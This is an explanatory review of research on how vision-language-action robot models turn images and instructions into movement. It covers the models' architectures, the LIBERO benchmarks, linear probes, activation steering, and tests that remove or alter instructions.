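# How vision-language-action models turn images and instructions into robot movement: evidence from activation injection, sparse autoencoders and linear probes

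## How a vision-language-action model turns images and words into movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink", and outputs movements for a robot. It is one kind of policy, which is the term in robotics for any rule or network that chooses a robot's next action from what the robot observes. Most VLAs begin as vision-language models, which have learned from web data to caption pictures and answer questions about them. Developers then train these models further to imitate the actions in recordings of robots performing tasks. For each moment in a recording, the network receives the images and the instruction, and training adjusts it so that its output comes closer to the recorded action.

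*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, in runs of 10 to 15 minutes. Nobody programmed the steps by which such a network turns an image into a movement, and watching a successful run does not reveal them. Research from 2025 and 2026 looks for these steps inside the networks. The central study, *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), compares six models with between 80 million and 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

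### One decision, step by step

Suppose π0.5 controls a simulated arm at a table, and the instruction is "put the cream cheese in the bowl". The network receives the current camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions.

The model first turns its inputs into tokens. A token is a slot in a sequence that holds a vector, which is a list of numbers. An image encoder divides each picture into small patches and produces a vector for each patch. A lookup table supplies a vector for each word or piece of a word. π0.5 also writes the robot's joint positions as text tokens.

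The sequence then passes through a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In π0.5, the transformer has 18 layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token's vector takes in information from other tokens. For example, the vector for "bowl" can take in information from the image patches that show a bowl. A small network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's existing vector, and the running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes while it runs, including those in the residual stream. In the experiments on VLAs, researchers read or overwrite these activations.

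The backbone is the part of the model that processes images and text. In π0.5, a second, smaller transformer called the action expert produces the movements. It has 300 million parameters and 18 layers of its own, and its vectors are half as wide as the backbone's (1,024 numbers against 2,048). At every layer, the expert's tokens can use information from the backbone's tokens, but not the other way round. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) chose this one-way arrangement in *π0*, the paper on the predecessor model, so that the backbone would keep working on the kinds of input it had been trained on earlier. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, point out that the expert has no other access to the scene, so whatever it uses about the bowl or the wording must come through the backbone. The arrangement also helps experimenters, because overwriting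 the expert's activations leaves the backbone's unchanged until the robot has moved and new images arrive.

The model outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions produced together. For π0.5, each chunk contains 50 actions. In the simulated tasks, each action has seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one for opening or closing it.

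The robot then carries out part or all of the chunk without using new camera images. On arms that take 20 actions per second, Black and colleagues ran 16 of π0's 50 actions, or 0.8 seconds of movement, before computing the next chunk. On robots that take 50 actions per second, they ran 25, or half a second of movement. Computing a chunk took 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card: 14 for encoding the images, 32 for the pass through the backbone and 27 for ten passes through the expert.

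Then the cameras record a changed scene and the cycle starts again. A rollout is one attempt at a task, and the success rate is the share of rollouts in which the robot completes the task. Grant and colleagues limit each rollout to 300 steps. If the robot carried out every action in each chunk, π0.5 would generate only six chunks in 300 steps, and a model with chunks of eight actions would generate 38.

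The robot's movements determine what the cameras record next, so an error in one chunk can affect the next. If the gripper is a centimetre off after the first chunk, the cameras record images that the demonstrations may not contain, and the model has to predict the next chunk from them. A policy can also recover from a bad chunk if it responds to the new images. The effect of a change inside the network on a single chunk therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on a rollout, which matters when comparing studies. Wulff and Cangelosi used 10,000 steps sampled from recorded demonstrations, so they could measure whether an altered instruction changes the predicted movement, but not whether the robot would still finish the task. Most of the results of Grant and colleagues come from full rollouts.

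### Four ways of producing an action

The models differ most in the last stage, where vectors become movements.

One approach is to predict actions the way a language model predicts text, one token after another. *OpenVLA* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that works this way. Its developers divided each dimension of the action into 256 bins and represented the bins with 256 tokens. The tokenizer of the underlying language model, Llama, reserved only 100 slots for new tokens, so they overwrote its 256 least used tokens. Predicting an action is slow because it takes seven tokens, generated in sequence. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) report 0.33 seconds for one action on a data-centre processor, at which rate a chunk of eight would take about 2.6 seconds. Discrete tokens also make the model easy to disrupt in experiments, because a small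 disturbance in the activations can move a value into the neighbouring bin, and the model then predicts the remaining tokens from the wrong one. Grant and colleagues started with OpenVLA and switched to its successor after their sparse autoencoders, one of the methods introduced below, reduced its success rate to zero at every layer except the last.

The successor, OpenVLA-OFT, uses continuous regression. Kim and colleagues gave the model empty slots for all the actions in a chunk, which it fills in a single pass. A small network, the regression head, maps the final layer's vectors at those positions directly to action values. Training minimises the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the predicted and the demonstrated values. With chunks of eight actions, these changes made action generation 26 times faster and raised the average success rate on the LIBERO benchmark from 76.5%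 to 97.1%.

A regression head makes only one prediction for each input, which could be a limitation. If half of the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the L1 loss is the same for either route and for every path between them, including the one into the obstacle. Yet Kim and colleagues found that regression performed about as well as diffusion, which can represent several possible movements. Perhaps the demonstrations rarely diverged in this way.

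π0.5, SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 use flow matching, a relative of diffusion in which the model turns random noise into an action chunk in small steps. Let $x_1$ be a demonstrated chunk and $x_0$ a chunk of random numbers from a normal distribution. Training mixes the two in proportions set by a number $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $t=1$ it is the demonstrated chunk. As $t$ grows, the mixture moves along a straight line with the constant velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The action expert receives the mixture $x_t$, the value of $t$ and the information $o$ from the backbone, and it has to predict that velocity. In the notation of Wulff and Cangelosi, the loss is

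$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_1}\left[\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t, t, o) - (x_1 - x_0)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $v_\theta$ is the network's prediction and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. (Both π papers print the target with the opposite sign, as noise minus action. With $t$ running from noise to action, the velocity along the line is $x_1 - x_0$.)

At run time there is no demonstration. The model draws fresh noise and repeatedly adds a small multiple of the predicted velocity:

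$$x_{t+\delta} = x_t + \delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, o)$$

π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA take ten steps with $\delta = 0.1$, and GR00T N1.5 takes four. For a single number the arithmetic is easy to follow. If the noise is −0.6 and the right action is 0.4, the velocity is 1.0, each of the ten steps adds 0.1, and the last one arrives at 0.4. A real network has to estimate the velocity from the noisy mixture and the scene, and where several movements would fit the scene, the starting noise helps to decide which one comes out. Two passes over identical images can therefore produce different chunks.

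ACT, the smallest of the six models, uses a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, an encoder compresses the demonstrated chunk into a code of 32 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the chunk from this code, the camera images and the joint positions. The loss is the reconstruction error plus ten times a penalty for codes that stray from a standard normal distribution. The code can capture differences in style between demonstrations, such as a faster or slower approach. At run time there is no chunk to encode, so the code is set to zero and the decoder uses only the camera images and joint positions. It outputs 100 steps at once, each with seven joint values for each of two arms. Grant and colleagues included ACT as a control because it takes no language instruction.

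### The six models

The sizes, layer counts and chunk lengths below follow Grant and colleagues.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Link from backbone to action expert | Action output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 80 million | image encoder, then a transformer encoder and decoder | no language backbone; the decoder works from the encoded camera views | variational decoder, 100 steps |
| SmolVLA | 450 million | 32 backbone, 32 expert | expert layers alternate between reading the backbone and reading the other action tokens | flow matching, 50 steps |
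| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 24 | no separate expert; one transformer generates actions from the encoded image and instruction | flow matching |
| π0.5 | 3 billion | 18 backbone, 18 expert | shared attention at every layer, from backbone to expert only | flow matching, 50 steps |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 billion | 12 backbone, 4 intermediate, 16 action layers | action layers alternate between reading the backbone's output and reading state and action tokens | flow matching, 16 steps |
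| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 32 | no separate expert; a regression head reads the last layer | continuous regression, 8 steps |

The link between the backbone and the action-generating part determines which experiments are possible. In π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5, researchers can disturb the two parts separately and compare the results. OpenVLA-OFT sends images, words and action slots through one stack of layers, so it has no boundary between the two parts. *Pri4R* (2026), which builds on both designs, describes the same contrast between a head that reads only the final layer and an expert that reads the backbone's internal states.

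Models with an expert also differ in how they arrange attention. *SmolVLA* (2025) reports that alternating the two kinds of attention gave higher success rates and faster computation, and that attention among the action tokens made movements smoother, especially on real robots. In SmolVLA, each action token can draw only on earlier ones in the chunk, whereas in π0.5 all of them can draw on each other. In GR00T N1.7, the later version that Wulff and Cangelosi studied, only every fourth action layer attends to the words of the instruction by default. The six models also differ in size, training data and robots, so a difference in behaviour between two of them rarely has a single obvious cause.

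### The benchmarks

Most of the experiments use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a single Franka Panda arm. Its four commonly used suites each have ten tasks and 500 demonstrations. Tasks in the Spatial suite differ in how the objects are laid out, while tasks in the Object suite differ in which object the robot has to pick up and place. The Long suite, also called LIBERO-10, contains longer tasks of mixed kinds.

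The Goal suite has ten tasks that share one scene, a table with objects including a bowl, cream cheese and a cabinet with drawers. One task is to put the cream cheese in the bowl, and another is to open the middle drawer. The starting image doesn't indicate which task is the right one. A policy that ignored the instruction and always carried out the same task would succeed in about a tenth of the rollouts across the suite. In the Object suite, by contrast, the objects in view may be enough to identify the task, in which case a policy could succeed without using the instruction.

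Grant and colleagues used the other three benchmarks less. They tested SmolVLA on MetaWorld, which has 50 tabletop tasks at four levels of difficulty. SimplerEnv simulates the Google Robot and the WidowX arm to test how well simulated results predict real ones, and they ran X-VLA on it as well as on LIBERO. They tested ACT on ALOHA, a two-armed setup with two simulated tasks. ACT passed a cube from one gripper to the other in all 100 baseline rollouts and completed an insertion task in 78%.

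### Does a successful policy use what it sees and reads?

In Grant and colleagues' baseline runs on LIBERO, the better models had high success rates, with OpenVLA-OFT averaging 95.4%, X-VLA averaging 95.2% and π0.5 reaching 93.2% on the Goal suite. But the test tasks are the same as those in the training demonstrations, with objects in much the same places, so a policy could score well in two ways. It might read the instruction, find the named object in the image and compute a path to it, or it might recognise the situation and run a movement stored from training, regardless of where the object now is. The question behind this research is which of the two a successful policy does. This matters because some policies fail when someone moves an object a few centimetres.

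When Kim and colleagues ran their models on a real two-armed robot with several cameras, the policies sometimes relied on coincidental patterns in the images and ignored the instruction. To fix this, they computed a scale and a shift from the average of the instruction's word vectors and applied them to the features of every image patch, which mixes the instruction into the visual information early in processing. Their LIBERO policies do not use this step.

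A behavioural test can partly show whether a policy is replaying stored movements, without examining the network's internals. Black and colleagues placed five objects in front of π0.5 in unfamiliar kitchens, named one of them and put that one farther away than the rest. A policy that could not interpret the command would have picked the right object about 20% of the time. π0.5 followed instructions much more often than π0 did, and it improved steadily as the number of homes in its training data rose. Stored coordinates would be little help in a kitchen the robot has never been in, so π0.5 cannot be purely replaying movements there. The policies in the LIBERO experiments, however, were further trained on a few hundred demonstrations in fixed scenes, so a finding about one of them may not hold for the broadly trained model it started from.

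Researchers study a model's activations to learn how it turns images and words into movement, and the central study combines three methods. A linear probe is a linear function trained to predict a quantity, such as the gripper's position, from a model's activations. Activation injection overwrites a model's activations during one rollout with activations from another. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that single directions correspond to recognisable things, such as an object or a phase of the movement.

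### The growth of the central study

Grant, Zhao and Wang of Case Western Reserve University have changed their study considerably since they submitted an abstract to the 2026 ICLR conference on machine learning. That abstract covers just over 25,000 rollouts on three models, π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and ACT. In it, they concluded that vision "completely dominates" language and that policies do as well with an empty instruction as with the correct one. They first posted the full paper, *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, in March 2026. Its project page lists more than 424,000 rollouts on six models, adding SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5 to the original three.

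A revised version of the paper, from October 2026, gives the total as over 420,000 and includes experiments in which π0.5 controls a physical UR10e arm. It also withdraws the blanket claim about language. On the wider set of tasks, the instruction mattered a great deal when the scene left the goal open. Results that other papers quote from the early version may therefore no longer reflect the authors' view.

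More than a third of the rollouts, over 164,700, come from GR00T N1.5. X-VLA, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT have between 70,000 and 75,000 each, SmolVLA has about 58,000 and ACT has 1,870. The total is a poor guide to how reliable any one result is, because it combines many separate experiments. The main results rest on 20 to 50 rollouts per task and condition, the earliest sweeps on five, and one screening experiment with OpenVLA-OFT on three. The physical arm ran only π0.5, so all comparisons between models come from simulation. The injection experiments on the arm used a single pair of tasks.

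## What linear probes can read from the activations

Linear probes are the simplest of the three methods because they leave the model unchanged. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about some quantity, such as the height of the gripper. Finding out whether the robot's movements depend on that information takes a further experiment.

### How a probe works

In the notation of Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, a probe is the function

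$$\phi(z) = w^\top z + b$$

where $z$ is an activation vector from one layer, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length and $b$ is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by its weight, adds up the products and then adds $b$. A layer produces one vector for each token, so researchers often average the vectors over all tokens first, which they call mean pooling.

To train a probe, they pass many recorded moments through the model and label each activation with the true value of the quantity, for example from the simulator. They choose $w$ and $b$ on one part of the data and test them on the rest. For action values, Grant and colleagues use ridge regression, which minimises

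$$\sum_i (w^\top z_i + b - y_i)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the true value and $\lambda$ sets a penalty on large weights. The penalty is useful because activation vectors in these models have between 480 and 4,096 numbers. With so many weights to adjust, a probe can otherwise fit chance patterns in its training data.

The usual score for a continuous quantity is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

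where $\hat y_i$ is the probe's output and $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always outputs the average scores 0. On new data the score can be negative.

Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that training a probe for gripper height gave $w = (4, 2)$ and $b = 1$. On four new moments it might perform like this:

| Activation | Calculation | Decoded height (cm) | True height (cm) |
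|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4·1 + 2·0 + 1 | 5 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 4·1 + 2·1 + 1 | 7 | 8 |
| (2, 2) | 4·2 + 2·2 + 1 | 13 | 12 |
| (3, 1) | 4·3 + 2·1 + 1 | 15 | 16 |

Each error is 1 cm, so the squared errors add up to 4. The true heights average 10 cm, and their squared distances from that average add up to 80. $R^2$ is therefore 1 − 4/80, or 0.95.

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the gripper is closed, the probe converts the sum into a probability. Researchers then usually score the probe by accuracy, the share of correct answers.

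### What researchers have decoded

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, used linear probes to read facts about the scene from OpenVLA's activations. They ran the model on the ten tasks of LIBERO's Spatial suite until they had five successful rollouts of each. Detector programs marked 236 statements true or false in every frame: 224 about objects, such as "the bowl is on the plate", and 12 about the action, such as "the gripper holds the bowl". The researchers kept each rollout entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, because successive frames are nearly identical and a probe tested on neighbours of its training frames would score too well.

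In most layers, the probes were more than 90% accurate. Lu and colleagues had expected early layers to be better for facts about objects and later layers for facts about the action, but found no such pattern. They suspect that the data made probing too easy, since only the two bowls change places between tasks and the robot always puts a bowl on the plate. Accuracy may also overstate how well the probes work, because the researchers removed statements that were true in less than 1% or more than 99% of frames but did not balance the rest. If a statement is true in 5% of frames, a probe that always answers "no" is 95% accurate.

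A policy could also represent what is about to happen. Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, using 400 LIBERO episodes with almost 67,000 steps in total. At each step, they averaged the model's input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, into one vector $e_t$. The probe's target was the change $e_{t+K} - e_t$ over the next $K$ steps. They chose the change because consecutive images look almost the same, so a probe for the future scene itself would score well by copying the present.

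The best probes' $R^2$ ranged from 0.09 for one step ahead in the Long suite to 0.67 for 30 steps ahead in the Object suite. Scores were higher at longer horizons because the change over a single step is mostly noise. Middle layers worked better than late ones. Molinari and colleagues also tried small neural networks as probes, but these never did significantly better than the linear ones.

Grant and colleagues probed for a wider range of quantities. In π0.5's backbone, a classifier identified the category of the prompt, such as an empty instruction or one with a swapped object name, with 99.3% accuracy. Other probes identified the task in OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.5 almost perfectly. Probes for the action values reached an $R^2$ of 0.97 to 0.98, which is not very surprising because the network is designed to compute those values. Robot state was harder to read, with an $R^2$ of only 0.45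 in π0.5's action expert.

For SmolVLA, Grant and colleagues divided the probe's $R^2$ by that of an oracle that predicts from the true simulator state, because even perfect information about the present doesn't fully determine the future. At a horizon of ten steps, this ratio was 0.58 for the expert and 0.13 for the backbone. They take the difference as evidence that the expert represents movement and the backbone represents the goal.

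In *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) found much more information about the robot's state in the backbones of π0, π0.5, π0-FAST (a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens) and OpenVLA. They tested the first three on LIBERO and on DROID, a dataset from real robot arms, and OpenVLA on another real-robot dataset. Using the best layer for each quantity, they decoded the gripper's position with an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 1.00 and its orientation with an $R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.99.

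Actions were harder to decode than states, especially in data from real robots, where the scores were about a third lower than on LIBERO. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that this gap could arise because policies trained on LIBERO learn a rigid mapping from the robot's state to its next action. Recorded actions from real robots are also noisier, which would lower the scores even if the networks were no different.

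| What the probe predicts | Model and part | Score | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object relations, grasp, movement target | OpenVLA, most layers | accuracy above 90% | Lu and colleagues |
| Change in the scene over 1 to 30 steps | OpenVLA, best layer | $R^2$ 0.09 to 0.67 | Molinari and colleagues |
| Category of the prompt | π0.5, backbone | accuracy 99.3% | Grant and colleagues |
| Goal, on the Goal suite | π0.5, backbone | accuracy 56.4% to 76.4% | Grant and colleagues |
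| Task | OpenVLA-OFT | accuracy 97.7% to 100% | Grant and colleagues |
| Task | GR00T N1.5, all layers | accuracy 100% | Grant and colleagues |
| Length of the rollout | OpenVLA-OFT | mean $R^2$ 0.87 | Grant and colleagues |
| Action values | π0.5 | $R^2$ 0.97 to 0.98 | Grant and colleagues |
| Robot state | π0.5, expert | $R^2$ 0.45 | Grant and colleagues |
| Robot state, relative to an oracle | SmolVLA, expert | ratio 0.58 | Grant and colleagues |
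| Robot state, relative to an oracle | SmolVLA, backbone | ratio 0.13 | Grant and colleagues |
| Gripper position | four backbones, best layer | $R^2$ 0.81 to 1.00 | Buurmeijer and colleagues |

Scores from different studies are hard to compare. An earlier version of the paper by Grant and colleagues reported an $R^2$ of about zero for robot state in π0.5's backbone, while Buurmeijer and colleagues got their highest average scores from the same backbone. Differences in how the two groups defined the state or averaged over tokens could explain the gap. Conclusions can also change between versions of a study. In an earlier workshop abstract, Buurmeijer and colleagues described the features relevant to actions in OpenVLA as "poorly linearly separable", but their current text reports predictive information in both kinds of architecture.

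### Why a high score may prove little

A probe can score well on information that was already obvious in the input. The prompt categories use different words, so a program that counted words could tell many of them apart. Each LIBERO task has its own instruction, and in some suites its own objects or layout. A probe's 100% accuracy on task identity therefore shows only that the network has preserved these differences.

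The same problem affects less obvious targets. Some tasks take longer than others, so a probe that can identify the task can also estimate the length of the rollout. In OpenVLA-OFT, the $R^2$ for length was already 0.845 at the first layer on the Goal suite. π0.5 also receives the robot's state as text tokens, so a probe may recover numbers that were in the input. OpenVLA is a better test because it received one image and no joint measurements in the experiments of Buurmeijer and colleagues. They could still decode the gripper's position from its activations.

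Low probe scores can also mislead. The instruction alone distinguishes the ten tasks of the Goal suite, yet probes for the goal in π0.5's backbone reached 76.4% at best. The words are in the input, so the information must be somewhere in the network. Averaging a few word tokens with hundreds of image tokens could hide it from the probes, and so could a small training set.

Several baselines would make the probe scores easier to interpret. The most direct is to train the same probe on the input embeddings, which shows how much the later layers add. Researchers can also probe an untrained network of the same shape, because even random layers preserve much of their input. Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well it can score by chance. For yes-or-no quantities, a probe should at least beat the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. A stricter test of probes for prompts and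 tasks would use wordings or scenes absent from their training data.

Molinari and colleagues were the only ones in these four studies to compare their probes systematically with both input-embedding and shuffled-label baselines. Probes with access to the activations beat those trained on embeddings alone in all four suites and at every horizon. All 123 probes with a positive $R^2$ also did better than chance in a test against 100 shufflings of the labels.

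Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA contains an internal world model, but their comparison supports a weaker claim. Averaging the embeddings over the image patches discards much of the information about where objects are. The network's layers work on the separate patches, so their output may just retain some of the information lost in averaging. In 12 of the 16 combinations of suite and horizon, the best probe received both the embeddings and the activations, so it had more input than the baseline. The arm also tends to move in similar ways at the same stage of a task, so a representation of the current stage would help to predict the next 30 steps even if the network could not predict the effects of an unfamiliar action.

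As a partial baseline, Lu and colleagues also probed the vectors that enter the first layer and found clearly lower accuracy. If they probed the vector of a single word token, however, the low accuracy would be unsurprising, because that vector contains no image information before the first layer. Grant and colleagues list no baselines beside their probe results except the oracle for SmolVLA, which corrects for how predictable the target is but not for what a probe could read from the input.

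### Decodable information and used information

Even a probe that beats every baseline shows only that information is decodable, meaning a linear function can extract it. The policy may not use that information, since later layers may ignore part of what earlier layers pass on. It does use the information if changing it would change the movement. The probe may also have found a correlate of what it was trained to predict. For example, if the gripper is always high while it carries an object, a probe for height could rely on activations that represent carrying.

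The probe's 99.3% score for prompt category is weak evidence about whether the model uses language. In their first abstract, Grant and colleagues used the score to argue that the language pathway is "read but not used". The revised paper reports the same score but no longer makes that general claim about language.

In the revised paper, Grant and colleagues make a similar inference when they dispute other researchers' suggestion that a fine-tuned π0.5 fails on displaced objects because its visual encoder has drifted. They argue that the fault must lie later, in the action pathway, because their probes decode grounding with over 99% accuracy. But the only π0.5 score above 99% in their table of probe results is for prompt category, and a probe for wording cannot show whether the activations contain a displaced object's new position.

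To test for use, researchers have to intervene. One method projects out the probe direction, which means removing the part of the activation that lies along $w$:

$$z' = z - \frac{w^\top z}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

In the example above, this turns both (1, 0) and (3, 1) into (0.2, −0.4), even though the true heights at those two moments differ by 12 cm. The original probe now outputs the constant $b$ for every input, and its $R^2$ falls to about zero or below. This drop follows from the arithmetic, so it is not a finding about the model. A newly trained probe might still recover some information about height from other directions that correlate with it.

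Grant and colleagues report that the robot's rollouts fail when they project the directions for the action values out of the activations, and they conclude that the network relies on the information in those directions. However, they don't give the number of rollouts or report a control in which they removed a random direction. Without this control, the failures could come from general damage to the activations.

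That possibility is realistic because these policies are easy to disrupt. In a separate experiment on π0.5, Grant and colleagues replaced activations in the action expert with random vectors of matched size, and success on the Object suite fell from 92% to 0%. Replacing a whole vector is a much larger change than removing one direction, so this result can't replace the missing control. A fair control would also have to match the size of the change, because a random direction in a 1,024-dimensional space usually accounts for very little of an activation, while the probe direction may account for a lot.

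### Moving a decoded quantity into a target range

Buurmeijer and colleagues went beyond removal and changed a decoded quantity to a value of their choice. They call their linear probe an observer. During a run, it calculates the current value $\hat\xi$ of some quantity from the averaged activation. If the value lies within a target range from $\xi_{\min}$ to $\xi_{\max}$, the activation stays as it is. If the value is too low, they add the vector

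$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

and if it is too high, they use $\xi_{\max}$ in place of $\xi_{\min}$. This is the smallest change that brings the decoded value into the range. Take the activation (1, 0) from the example, with a decoded height of 5 cm, and a target of at least 15 cm. The edit is 10 · (4, 2)/20 = (2, 1), which gives the activation (3, 1) and a decoded height of exactly 15 cm. Adding (2.5, 0) would also give 15 cm, but that vector is longer.

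The observer takes an average over tokens as input, but the model uses a separate vector for each token. Buurmeijer and colleagues therefore add the same $u$ to every token's vector. They prove that this is the smallest total change that shifts the average by $u$, because any differences between the tokens' edits would make the total change larger without moving the average.

Adding a multiple of $w$ to the activations changes the decoded value by a predictable amount, but it may not change the robot's behaviour as intended. As a first check, the researchers made such edits at one layer of π0 and π0-FAST over 50 LIBERO episodes. Stronger edits generally produced larger changes in the intended component of the movement, such as vertical displacement. The gripper command responded less regularly, and edits in later layers had less effect, perhaps because the activations there are larger. General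 damage to the model is unlikely to produce such an ordered response, so this is better evidence of a causal role than failed rollouts alone.

They then ran π0.5 in closed loop, so each edited movement changed what the cameras recorded next. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, they required the robot to lift objects by no more than 10 cm, or by at least 20 cm, while carrying them. The edits kept the robot within these limits much more often, and it still completed most tasks. Changing the instruction had almost no effect. Drawing up to 100 action chunks and choosing one that met the limit succeeded in less than 10% of rollouts and raised computing time by 583%, compared with about 1% for the edits. Clipping the commanded motion also worked well, though, so enforcing such a limit doesn't require access to the network's internals.

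Clipping cannot as easily control which object the robot chooses or which part of an object it grasps. For these cases, Buurmeijer and colleagues compared their edits with changed instructions and with value vectors, an earlier steering method that acts on the network's feed-forward layers. The table shows how often each method produced the intended behavior.

| Preferred behaviour | Rollouts per method | Unmodified π0.5 | Changed instruction | Value vectors | Smallest edit |
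|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at its base (simulation) | 100 | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by its handle (real arm) | 50 | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender (real arm) | 50 | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven (real arm) | 50 | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The blender and oven tests measured only whether the robot handled the chosen object successfully, not whether it went on to complete the task. The researchers stress that the method does not guarantee safety. Even with 50 successes in 50 rollouts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends down to about 93%.

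These experiments show that a direction found by a linear probe can influence what a robot does over a whole rollout, but they are less clear about what the direction represents. Buurmeijer and colleagues fitted the observers to 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy, and in the mug test only seven of those ended with the preferred grasp. The resulting direction might represent the handle, a path of approach or some other difference between the two groups of rollouts. The closed-loop comparisons also lack a random edit of the same size as a control. This matters most for the blender and the oven, because the unmodified policy chose each object about half the time and a small edit in almost any direction might have changed the choice.

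## What happens when the instruction changes and the scene does not

Probes can identify an instruction from a model's activations, but they don't show whether the robot acts on it. A more direct test keeps the scene the same, changes only the words and compares the rollouts. Grant and colleagues ran this test, which they call counterfactual prompting, on the five models that take instructions. They used six conditions:

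- the correct instruction;
- a null prompt, meaning an empty instruction;
- a negated instruction ("Don't pick up X");
- an instruction with the wrong object name;
- a general command ("Move slowly");
- an instruction that changes in the middle of the rollout.

They give no separate result for the mid-run change, which could have shown how long a policy goes on using its instruction.

In every condition, the simulator checks whether the robot has completed the original task. If the robot completes it despite an altered instruction, the policy has ignored the change. A failure is harder to interpret. When the instruction names another object, the simulator records a failure whether the robot fetched that object or did nothing useful.

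### Removing the instruction

| Model | Tasks | Correct instruction | Empty instruction | Wrong object named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO Object | 99.2% | 96% | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | LIBERO Object | 93% | 70% | 50% |
| X-VLA | LIBERO Object | 100% | 60% | 60% to 90% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO Object | 91.0% | 31.6% | – |
| SmolVLA | LIBERO Object | 89.2% | 0% | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO Goal | 98.8% | 12% | – |
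| X-VLA | LIBERO Goal | 94% | 10% | 4% to 10% |
| π0.5 | LIBERO Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% | – |
| GR00T N1.5 | LIBERO Goal | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | LIBERO Spatial | 92.4% | 58% | – |
| π0.5 | LIBERO Spatial | 92.8% | 55.0% | – |
| X-VLA | LIBERO Spatial | 98% | 48% | 44% to 58% |
| GR00T N1.5 | LIBERO Long | 83% | 67% | 47% |
| X-VLA | LIBERO Long | 87.6% | 28% | – |
| SmolVLA | MetaWorld, easy | 85% | 82% | – |
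| SmolVLA | MetaWorld, hard | 62% | 41% | – |

The null-prompt results for π0.5 use 500 rollouts per suite, and those for OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA use 50. The rates with the correct instruction come from separate baseline runs for OpenVLA-OFT, for π0.5 on the Spatial suite and for X-VLA on the Long suite.

The π0.5 figures differ sharply from those in an earlier manuscript, where Grant and colleagues reported that an empty instruction lowered success only from 77.4% to 77.0% on the Object suite and from 83.3% to 80.0% on the Goal suite. Another table in the same manuscript listed π0.5's success without an instruction as 0% on every suite. The revised figures are more trustworthy because a second batch of 50 rollouts per suite gave similar results.

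On the Goal suite, all four models in the table lost most or all of their successes. The success rates of OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA were close to 10%, which is what a policy would reach by always carrying out the same task. This suggests that the robot carries out one task regardless of the instruction.

A related experiment by Grant and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the instruction with a filler string of function words, then tried to restore the missing goal by editing activations. With the filler alone, X-VLA still completed one of the ten Goal tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 6 of 30 rollouts, all on the same two tasks. Apparently, these policies keep moving without a meaningful instruction, and the movement happens to fit one or two of the tasks.

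The null prompt is empty, so the input is shorter than in training, which alone might disrupt the network. The filler string tests this because it has as many tokens as the real instruction. With the filler, π0.5's successes on the Goal suite still fell from 139 to 12 in 150 rollouts, and GR00T N1.5's fell from 91 to 3 in 100, so missing tokens can't be the main cause of the failures. But a string of function words is also unfamiliar to the policy, so the test doesn't fully separate the effects of missing information and strange input.

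### When the scene leaves the goal open

Grant and colleagues explain this pattern by proposing that language matters when the scene leaves the goal open. The scene does so in the Goal suite, where all tasks share one scene, but perhaps not in the Object suite, where the objects in view may reveal the task. They put this more strongly in their earlier manuscript, writing that sensitivity to language depends on the task's structure, not the model's architecture.

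The Goal results fit the rule well, but the Object results don't fit its strong version, that the scene alone decides whether language matters. OpenVLA-OFT completed 96% of the Object rollouts without an instruction, so the images must contain enough information to identify the task. Under the strong version, the other models should have done about as well, but their success rates were 70%, 60%, 31.6% and 0%.

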